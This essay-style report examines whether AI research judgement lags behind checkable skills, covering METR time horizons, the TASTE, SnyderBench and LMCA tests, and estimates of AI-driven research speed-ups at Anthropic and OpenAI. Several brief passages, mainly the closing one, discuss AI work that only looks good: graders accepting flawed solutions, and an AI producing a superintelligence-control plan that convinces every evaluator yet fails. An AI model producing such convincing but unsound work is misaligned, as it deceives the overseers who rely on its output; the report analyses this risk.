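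chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ time horizon)^k)

where k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When a task is as long as the time horizon, the chance is 50% whatever k is. If k were 1, a model with a 40-hour time horizon would succeed at 80% of 10-hour tasks and 20% of 160-hour tasks.

A time horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long a model can work unattended. It is also an average over very uneven results. GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

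The older set of tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so the November update added much longer ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that leading models can complete has been doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate of about tenfold a year.

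The trend in METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. But the time horizons rose by 28–47% when the analysis accounted for people's failed attempts, and a systematic error in the human times could more than double or halve the horizons. The trend could also be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are.

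The same proportional increase in human completion time makes tasks much harder for AI systems at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means the time horizon can keep doubling at a steady rate even when the underlying ability starts improving faster or slower.

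A larger limitation for research is that the tasks in the older set came mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and had clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* notes that the three measures on which it found faster progress mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, so the speed-up may not extend to other work.

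AI time horizons may be much shorter on real work than on benchmark tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that time horizons at an 80% success rate are 33 times as long on METR's scale as on real work inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long as on work inside Google. He estimated the METR figures from a different index of AI ability, so the exact ratios deserve little weight.

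### METR's tests of judgement

METR had already found, in its risk report for February and March 2026, that agents were exceptionally strong where progress was easy to verify and many approaches were easy to try, but had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human experts". *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) cites both findings as evidence that models are worse at tasks nobody can verify.

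In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

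The November update included two tasks that depend heavily on judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. A good evaluation has to measure an ability that matters and leave no easy way to cheat, and nobody can be sure of either until models have taken it.

Accounts of the result differ. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Faisal likewise reports that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work. But Newsroom America also quotes METR describing newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier as "clearly below the bar".

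These statements conflict if passing meant that METR would use the evaluation. METR may have set a lower bar, or the reporters may have combined results for different models. METR's own wording is the better guide, and it describes a marginal pass after a year of clear improvement. That result is still much weaker than Opus 5.5's on TasteVal, where the model beat the best experts.

In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. The verdicts on evaluation design illustrate the difficulty, because going from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is progress but can't be expressed as a doubling time, and another group of researchers might have set the bar elsewhere.

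### TASTE and the cost of agreement

TASTE, which Baig and colleagues published in August 2026, tests whether a model can tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as what research would help if defences against malicious instructions did well in tests but failed against new attacks. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

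The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other discussion pair.

| Preferences included | Agreement | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% | 370 |
| All, after discussion | 49% | 353 |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% | 65 |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least two points apart | 83% | 19 |

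Across all judgments, the researchers agreed about as often as they would by chance, and discussion alone didn't raise agreement. Agreement was higher only among researchers who felt strongly confident after discussing the proposals, and higher still when they also saw a large difference in quality.

A simple model shows what these percentages could mean. Suppose one proposal really is better, each researcher picks it with probability q, and their errors are independent. Then

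chance that two researchers agree = q² + (1 − q)²

If researchers made mistakes independently, agreement of 53% would mean that each is right about 62% of the time. A model learning from their judgements would need about 17 times as many as it would from a perfect judge. Agreement of 77%, the estimate for the finished benchmark, would mean that each is right about 87% of the time, and the model would need about twice as many as from a perfect judge. In practice, experts share some mistakes, so they can agree more often without being right more often.

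The filters made the judgements much more consistent by discarding most of them. Only 19 of the 353 comparisons after discussion met the final conditions for confidence and score difference. To get enough pairs, Baig and colleagues also compared proposals written for different questions, and these pairs make up 74 of the 92 in the benchmark.

TASTE therefore measures whether a model recognises differences that were obvious to at least one confident researcher. It leaves out close calls, the decisions a laboratory most needs help with. It probably also leaves out many ideas that divide experts, as the immune-system explanation of CRISPR did. A model could score 100% and still be poor at spotting such ideas.

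Models did badly even on the clear cases. Fable 5 scored 60%, compared with an estimated 77% for the researchers and 50% for guessing. The other 18 models' scores could easily have come from chance, including that of Opus 5.0, which had slightly outperformed the best experts on TasteVal.

Fable 5's lead may be partly due to luck. If 19 models each guessed independently on 92 pairs, the best would score about 60% on average. But two other results suggest that Fable 5 has some real ability. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it used more reasoning, with a similar rise when it scored one proposal at a time, and it correctly judged 69% of the pairs from different questions.

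Fable 5 was right on 60% of all pairs and 69% of those 74, which means it got only about a quarter of the remaining 18 right. That is worse than guessing, so it was probably making a consistent mistake on pairs from the same question. Baig and colleagues found a likely cause. Models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to focus on that. When the researchers removed the question, models' accuracy on these 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

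The probabilities the models gave also changed by up to 25 percentage points when the proposals appeared in the opposite order. Showing examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. The models' explanations suggest that they often used the examples to work out which techniques particular researchers liked.

The test may make models look worse than they are. Opus 4.6 wrote every proposal and filtered them through several rounds, so it may already have removed the weaknesses that models find easiest to see. The researchers also had only 90 minutes to score 15 proposals on their own, or six minutes per proposal, before an hour of discussion. A reader of Baig and colleagues' post objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. More time might have led the researchers to agree more, or shown that some of their confident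 preferences were wrong.

### SnyderBench: better designs, weaker questions

TASTE uses one overall judgement, while SnyderBench separates the value of a research question from the quality of the study that would answer it. Hall and Myers (2026) describe the SnyderBench test in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*. They had 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, propose studies of American politics. Each model made 15 attempts, and together they produced more than 260 usable proposals. For guidance, the models received summaries of 22 papers by James Snyder, a leading political scientist who had been one of Hall's advisers.

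AI judges and doctoral students in American politics then compared the models' proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which was which. They answered two questions:

1. Which design would answer its own research question more convincingly?
2. If nobody knew the answers yet, which study would teach people more about something important in American politics?

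GPT-4 beat Snyder on design only 9% of the time. Early models often proposed comparing states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, which can mislead because the two groups may differ in other ways. Models released in 2026 looked for natural experiments, in which something close to chance decides who is affected. Almost all of these models beat Snyder more than half the time.

Models mostly lost on the value of the question. This looks like the split that *TastyBench* describes, with models strong at choosing an approach and weak at choosing a problem. But Hall and Myers found that the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were more valuable. They suggest that the quality of a political science question may not be a meaningful concept, or that people may value a question partly because a person thought of it.

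The graders did not know who had written each proposal, so they could not favour human authors directly. Random verdicts can't explain the losses either, because they would split the wins about evenly. Some graders must have shared a preference for Snyder's questions, even if the human graders agreed too little for Hall and Myers to find a consistent pattern. The preference may have come mostly from the AI judges, or the graders may have recognised the kind of question political scientists already consider important. Hall and Myers chose graders who did not know Snyder's work well, but the field has had decades to absorb his questions.

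Both comparisons were also uneven. Snyder's highly cited papers are his successes, so the models' questions were compared with ones that had already proved fruitful. The models had the advantage on design, because Snyder had to find data and make his studies work, some of them decades ago, while a model could propose an elegant natural experiment without checking that the records exist. A fairer test would compare models' proposals with researchers' new, untested ones, which Hall and Myers say they would like to try with Snyder.

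### Judging arguments

LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) tests a narrower skill. Emery Cooper and colleagues collected 560 short texts that each defend a position on a subject such as decision theory, philosophy or AI risk, along with 1,461 arguments against them. People may never agree about the positions, but they can often agree that a particular objection misses the point. Cooper rated nearly all the arguments, and others also rated some.

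The raters followed a detailed rubric with seven scores, including how central, strong and correct an argument is. According to Epoch AI, a model's result is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100, so 0 is no better than chance and 100 is a perfect match. Because the experts' ratings contain errors, even an ideal judge would score about 85. To estimate that ceiling, four to six people independently rated about 50 of the arguments, then spent seven to eight hours in total discussing them.

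The ceiling makes it possible to distinguish a model's errors from noise in the raters' scores. A correlation of 0.85 means that an ideal judge could account for about 72% of the variation in the ratings (0.85² ≈ 0.72). If models stopped improving at a score of 85, noise in the ratings would be enough to explain it, but a model that stopped at 60 would have a real weakness, or at least a different standard from the experts'.

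Models were approaching the ceiling by August 2026 but had not reached it. LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which Cooper and colleagues built from three tests. The second test, DTBench, has 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory, including some about a model interacting with copies of itself. Fable 5 answered 98% correctly. The third, ACCoRD, checks whether a model's opinions are consistent. For example, a model should not think that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. This check needs no expert opinion, although consistent beliefs can still be wrong.

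Cooper and colleagues estimated that the highest realistic score on the whole index is about 91. Opus 5.0 led with 73.6, and scores had risen at a roughly steady pace since late 2024. They loosely expected LMCA scores to start levelling off near their ceiling around August 2027.

The same model was near chance on TASTE, so the differences between the tests matter. A reader can often decide whether an objection works by thinking about it, while judging a research proposal requires predicting what experiments will find. LMCA also includes very poor arguments, which make it easier to get the ranking broadly right, while TASTE's proposals had all passed the same filters. Cooper contributed to nearly all the LMCA ratings, so a model can do well partly by learning one person's standards.

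Some of this judgement can be taught. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a model trained on LMCA's ratings. On one held-out set of arguments, the original model gave nearly a third of the worthless AI-written critiques a score of at least 0.9. After training, it gave none of them a score that high. The original model also overrated worthless critiques written by AI more often than equally bad ones written by people (29% compared with 10%).

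The trained model may simply have learned not to overrate fluent, confident writing, which would be a real but limited improvement. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* adds that AI judges had helped select the AI-written arguments for the dataset, so the worthless ones that remained may have been unusually likely to fool such judges.

### Poor judgement or a poorly defined target?

Models may do badly on these tests because they lack experts' judgement, or because experts themselves share no common standard. If models lack judgement, experts should agree with one another but not with models, and better models or training on expert ratings should narrow the gap. If there is no common standard, experts should agree little more often than chance, and models should stay near chance however capable they become. Training might teach a model one group's preferences, but that would not help it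 predict another group's.

The LMCA results are consistent with models lacking judgement, since raters agree fairly well, models fall short of the ceiling, and newer models come closer. The results from METR's evaluation-design task are also consistent with this, since METR's researchers saw a clear improvement in a year. So are those from the filtered part of TASTE, where researchers agreed with one another far more often than models agreed with them.

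The lack of a shared standard better explains the results for the unfiltered TASTE judgements and SnyderBench's value question. Human graders showed little or no consistent agreement on either. A model that disagrees with one grader may therefore do no worse than another human grader would, so these results are weak evidence that people make these judgements better than models.

The discussions behind TASTE show why the researchers disagreed. Baig and colleagues transcribed them and sorted the causes:

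| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| They expected different experimental results or AI behaviour | 23% |
| They weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently | 21% |
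| Other | 19% |

The first four causes account for 37% of the disagreements. Clearer writing, more careful reading or a literature search could remove many of these, and AI systems could help with all three. Another 23% came from different expectations about the world. These disagreements often have a right answer that nobody knows yet, so a model with better predictions could outperform the experts while disagreeing with them. Only the 21% that came from different priorities clearly lack a common standard, and even there a research director could choose the priorities and ask a model to apply them.

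Expert disagreement therefore limits what these tests can measure more than it limits what models can learn. It also means that matching the experts' score would not show that a model chooses good research, because the experts may share a mistake.

A more direct test would be to carry out a random sample of proposals, including some that experts disliked, and see whose ratings best predicted the results. Baig and colleagues based their proposals on human ones that were each meant to take one or two people four months, with up to $15,000 a month for computing. Testing all 50 proposals in the benchmark on that scale would cost up to $3 million in computing and take 17 to 33 years of researchers' time. The test would show which projects worked, but people would still have to judge which results were worth having.

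## How much the gap slows AI research inside the companies

AI companies already employ people to choose research questions, so they do not have to wait for models that can do it well. How much this human work slows them down depends on its share of the research and on how much AI speeds up the rest.

### The bottleneck calculation

Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI cannot speed up a share s of the work. That part still takes 100 × s days. If AI makes the rest k times as fast, the rest takes 100 × (1 − s) ÷ k days. Dividing the old total by the new one gives

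total speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/k)

Suppose AI makes the checkable work in a 100-day project ten times as fast but doesn't speed up the rest. If half of the work is hard to verify, the project takes 55 days, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. If a fifth is hard to verify, it takes 28 days, a speed-up of about 3.6 times.

| Share AI cannot speed up | Rest 10 times as fast | Rest 100 times as fast | Rest instant |
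|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

The last column is 1 ÷ s, the largest total speedup a company can get without speeding up the hard-to-verify work. Near that limit, a little help with judgement raises the total more than a lot of extra help with coding. In the 50% case, doubling the speed of the hard-to-verify half would raise the total speedup from 1.8 to 3.3.

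The formula assumes a fixed mix of work, which companies can change. One option is to move people between jobs, but that only gets a company up to the formula's figure. Suppose 50 people choose and judge projects and 50 build them. If AI makes the builders ten times as productive and nobody changes jobs, the company finishes no more projects than before, because it still chooses them at the old rate. If 41 builders switch to choosing, and are as good at it as their colleagues, the company finishes about 1.8 times as many. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes a small shift of this kind. One team had held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. When agents took over much of the troubleshooting, the team stopped holding them to free up time for improving other systems.

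Faster experiments can speed up a company's research more than the formula implies. Suppose a researcher spends five days choosing the best of ten ideas and five days testing it. If agents cut a test to half a day, the project takes five and a half days. But the researcher could instead test all ten ideas at once, which takes half a day and ten times as much computing power. This works for ideas that a small, clear test can settle, but it does not help researchers decide whether to spend months on a full-scale training run or whether a question was worth asking.

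Computing power may therefore be the tighter limit. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the number of chips allocated to reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed chips, so researchers evidently had more experiments waiting than chips to run them on. A shortage of chips also makes judgement more valuable, because a researcher who picks better experiments can run fewer.

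### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), this took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

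METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Growth of Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
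| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The estimate that includes other developers is noticeably lower. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

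METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but had no comparison group with which to measure AI's share. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

Readers also cannot check much of this for themselves. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine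 it.

METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Outsiders therefore cannot tell how closely METR examined research judgement as a possible bottleneck, or what it found.

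Anthropic's own estimate was similar, but it hedged the public and private versions differently. In August, it said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it more likely too high than too low, but still thought a figure above 2 was plausible.

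The index is also limited because it measures progress on tasks with clear answers. Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast at programming and more slowly at judging research, and the index would mostly show the programming gains. Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins, would be a useful second check because it does not depend on practice with verifiers, although it too provides little direct evidence of research taste. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December, a month after OpenAI published its own.

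### What OpenAI's agents finish

OpenAI has published more detail about which work its agents can do. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), from 18 November, covers tasks that its researchers delegated to agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the share that agents completed without anyone stepping in:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
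|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These tasks are not a random sample of AI research, because researchers choose what to delegate. They may have become better at picking tasks that suit agents, which would raise the success rate even if the agents had not improved. They may also have started delegating harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement.

The scoring also affects which tasks are counted. In its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If the November figures follow the same rule, they exclude many of the tasks that are hardest to verify. For example, when a researcher asks an agent which of three projects to pursue, it is unlikely to be clear that week whether the agent succeeded.

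*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a trained model. Those failures are hard to explain by a missing verifier, because engineers can test inference code and measure its speed. The size and complexity of the code seem a more likely cause. Some of what still slows OpenAI down is therefore difficult engineering, and reinforcement learning should be able to make agents better at it.

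People still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. In the September report, high-level planning made up very little of the text that agents produced. That figure is hard to interpret because a decision to cancel a project takes one sentence, while its code takes thousands of lines.

In interviews for the November report, researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last. These recollections cover only a few ideas, and people may remember their own contributions best, but the interviews suggest that agents had begun to help with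 work that people had until recently done alone.

### How much faster researchers work

Doubling the pace of AI progress requires more than doubling the speed of researchers, because a model's ability depends on the computing power used to train it as well as on the better methods they discover. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

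Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that researchers' work and experimental computing power matter equally:

pace of better methods ∝ √(researchers' work × experimental computing power)

With computing power unchanged, researchers must work four times as fast to double the rate at which methods improve, and nine times as fast to triple it. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra thinks the speed-up needed by now may be about tenfold. Anthropic staff have informally reported a similar gain of about 12 times.

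Others think the gain is much smaller. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which is about an earlier model, calls even a fourfold gain very unlikely. It defines a fourfold gain as AI helping as much as if every employee worked four times as fast, in meetings and thinking as well as coding.

Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, though it says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. Using that report, METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents alone have made researchers more than twice as productive, if the code is as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

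OpenAI's survey of 101 people suggests a smaller figure. The median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team for three months of access to frontier agents. Taken literally, this answer means that 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, or about 1.7 times as much per person.

The bottleneck formula gives an upper limit on s for each estimate. If researchers really work ten times as fast, at most a tenth of their work can still be going at its old speed, even if AI does the rest instantly.

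| Estimate | Researchers' speed-up | Most work AI can have left at its old speed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's survey | About 1.7 | 60% |
| METR's twofold pace, with 80% of the increase due to AI | At least 1.8 | 56% |
| Kwa | More than 2 | Under 50% |
| Cotra, at the start of the acceleration | 4–9 | 11–25% |
| Cotra, by November 2026 | About 10 | 10% |

The estimates vary too widely to settle how much research depends on human judgement. The survey is hypothetical, and Cotra's figures depend heavily on the square-root assumption. But if Cotra is right, AI must already be speeding up some of the choosing and judging, or replacing it with cheap experiments, because these activities very likely took at least a tenth of researchers' time before.

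### Which activities anyone measures

The disagreement persists partly because companies mostly measure what is easy to count. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a more systematic approach, modelled on O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American occupations and their tasks. Epoch AI lists more than sixty tasks in AI research and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task with little or no human involvement. At 3, AI does large parts of the task while a person makes the decisions and combines the parts. At 4, AI does most of the task from a broad request while a person supervises.

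In its September report, OpenAI used this inventory's six categories to classify what its agents do. The table lists these categories alongside the measures in OpenAI's two reports and what those measures do not establish.

| Category | Examples | What OpenAI has measured or asked about | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to drop | Share of agents' text | Whether the choices were good |
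| Design | Research ideas, specifications | Researchers' accounts of where ideas came from | Whether better ideas went unnoticed |
| Build | Code, datasets | Lines of code, success at coding tasks | Whether the code was worth writing |
| Run | Training runs, hardware | Number of experiments, success at monitoring | Whether the experiments taught anyone anything |
| Analyse | Interpreting experiments and models | Share of agents' text | Whether the conclusions were right |
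| Communicate | Findings, feedback, decisions | Share of agents' text | Whether colleagues made better decisions |

The measures are strongest for building and running, which are also the easiest activities to check. For deciding, the available figure measures how much agents write, not how well they choose. Tests such as TASTE measure the quality of those choices directly, but they use proposals written for the test.

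Anthropic's main measure has a similar problem. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks how much of the company's research AI carries out. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, with tasks weighted by human working time. Leading a task means about the same as a 4 on Epoch AI's scale. AI also saves time on tasks that people lead, so the other 74% is not the s in the formula. Claude supplied some of the ratings, and a model that misjudges research may also misjudge its own share of the work.

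Epoch AI's ratings are subjective estimates, and it warns that the list describes how people do research now. AI systems might make progress in a different way, or make some tasks unnecessary. For example, if agents can share their results directly, there may be no need to write a memo summarising them.

### A controlled test of speed

A randomised experiment avoids the problems of surveys and company records, but METR has found it hard to run one. In early 2025, it compared experienced developers working with and without AI and found that AI tools slowed them down by about 20%. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the follow-up gave unreliable results because more and more developers declined to take part rather than work without AI, and those who gained most from AI were probably the most likely to decline.

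METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, instead gave everyone AI and randomised which model they used. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

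Everyone in the pilot did the same task, which removes an important source of error. METR (2026) explains in an earlier survey that people with AI tools take on extra tasks that AI does quickly but that were not worth doing before, so they can look much faster without producing much more of value.

However, the 1.8 figure compares two AI models, so it does not measure how much faster people work with either model than without AI. The task was also almost ideal for verification, because the goal of making the script faster was already set and participants could see within minutes, by timing it, whether a change had helped. The pilot is good evidence that newer models speed up the parts of research that are easy to check. A similar trial on choosing experiments or interpreting unclear results would measure the gap, but it would need judges who agree with one another.

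### A cap, a drag or neither

Hard-to-verify work does not appear to have capped AI research yet. If it had, progress would have levelled off while agents kept getting better at everything else, and METR found the opposite over the year to October 2026. Progress could still reach a cap soon. If AI can never speed up half of researchers' work, they can never work more than twice as fast, and some of the estimates above are already close to that. A sustained threefold acceleration due to AI would rule out this twofold limit, because less than a third of the work could still be taking as long as before.

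There is better evidence for a drag on research. OpenAI's researchers still choose the priorities, find their agents' judgement poor and often have to step in. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before the September report needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI also expects the least automatable tasks to take up a growing share of researchers' effort, as the formula predicts. But interventions can correct coding mistakes as well as bad research decisions, and scarce chips and difficult engineering also slow research, so nobody yet knows how much of the drag comes from hard-to-verify work. In its November report, OpenAI began to track where researchers spend their time. If they spend more of it choosing and judging research while progress slows, the gap will have become a serious constraint.

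## Whether the gap could last

The gap in research judgement could last a few years, with models reaching expert level on hard-to-verify work somewhat later than on checkable work. It could outlast the automation of engineering, so that AI systems write all the code and run all the experiments while people still choose what to study. Or it could be permanent. People on both sides of the debate often argue well for one of these possibilities and then draw conclusions about another.

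### The case for a short lag

Todd argues that people who expect a long delay mistake AI's weaker performance on harder-to-verify tasks for slow improvement. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on these tasks. In his view, verifiability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on them but take longer. He expects four more years of existing trends to make AI superhuman at many of them.

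His examples include law and finance. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 could not complete any of a set of realistic legal tasks from the company Harvey. By November, GPT-6.2 completed about 16% of them. In January, the hedge fund manager Ken Griffin called AI's output mostly "garbage". Four months later, he said that AI agents were doing work in hours or days that usually took people with advanced degrees weeks or months.

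Todd rightly distinguishes being behind from improving slowly, but a lag stays short only if the weaker skills also improve quickly. Suppose models gain 10 points a year on checkable tasks and are 20 points behind on other tasks, a lag of two years. If they also gain 10 points a year on the other tasks, the lag stays at two years. If they gain only 5, their scores on those tasks will take four years to reach today's score on checkable tasks, and the lag will have grown to four years. Todd accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average, in which case their lag is growing.

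The TasteVal experiment with hidden scores allows a rough comparison of the two rates. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5.0, Jaffe and Sherburn's compute multiplier rose eightfold when the models could see their scores and about ninefold when they could not. Since the leading models' multiplier has been doubling every three months, hiding the scores set Opus 5.0 back by only about three months. This result fits Todd's view well, but it comes from two models and four tasks, and people chose the problems.

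Nobody has a comparable trend for choosing problems. Nearly all the models in TASTE scored close to chance, and the graders in SnyderBench agreed too little about which questions were valuable. Todd's two-year estimate therefore has little support for the part of research taste that is hardest to check.

### What the trends can predict

Todd extends the trend in LMCA scores since 2023 and projects that models will match human experts at judging conceptual arguments in the first half of 2028. This is a fairly modest extrapolation. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), by AI Futures Project, which also produced the scenario *AI 2027*, suggests guessing that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. By that rule, three years of LMCA scores are enough to support a forecast about 2028, but not quite Todd's four more years.

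LMCA also can't show how quickly models would pull ahead of experts, though it could show them catching up. It measures how closely a model agrees with human raters, so a model that judged arguments better than the raters would lose points wherever the raters were wrong. Progress may slow before models catch up if the remaining disagreements concern the hardest arguments.

The forecast also depends on the measure. TasteVal's compute multiplier supports a forecast of rapid change, while the final scores from the same experiments support one of steady progress.

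Even AI's current ability on long tasks is uncertain. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports that METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told him that adding or removing one task could have changed the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. Testing on longer tasks would help, but paying one programmer to complete a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee expects the abilities people can measure to diverge further from the ones they care about.

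There are some signs that progress on real work is falling further behind progress on benchmarks. Naam finds that between June and October 2026, the length of tasks AI could reliably complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than extrapolations from benchmarks had predicted. If that continues, the lag on real work will grow, though four months is a short period. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* notes that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on a benchmark of professional work while AI's effects on the economy remained muted. It compares relying on such tests to "searching under the streetlight", because tests that run quickly and automatically need clean tasks with definite endings.

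Second Thoughts' *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* argues that forecasts of AI progress are unreliable because nobody has properly described, let alone measured, what people do. It quotes Jack Morris's joke that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis before it could reliably plan him a weekend in Boston. Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026.

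### The case for a lasting gap

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI systems get good at what they can practise, and that most work is recorded only in descriptions of it. Programmers have left a vast public record of code, but there is no similar record of people negotiating or raising money for a company. Training a model on books about such work is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

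Reed argues that more efficient learning would not help, because there is often no relevant data to learn from. Simulations would not help either, because much of the missing information is about how people will respond to something new, and that information does not exist until they respond. AI would therefore master most work only as fast as businesses deploy it and share the results.

This argument is strong for selling products or running a company, but much weaker for AI research. Reed concludes that automating AI research would not quickly produce superintelligence in other fields, but he treats the automation itself as plausible because AI companies can practise research on their own computers. Even in other fields, his argument implies a delay that depends on how quickly AI spreads. Todd reports that spending on AI for legal work roughly tripled in 2026, so the missing data may arrive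 fairly soon in some fields.

Training on substitutes is a more direct problem for AI research, because it can reward work that only looks good. Reed notes that even in software, human maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* applies this worry to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend. An AI system could produce a plan for controlling superintelligence that convinces every human evaluator. The decisive test would be to build the superintelligence, and the result could be disastrous if the plan failed.

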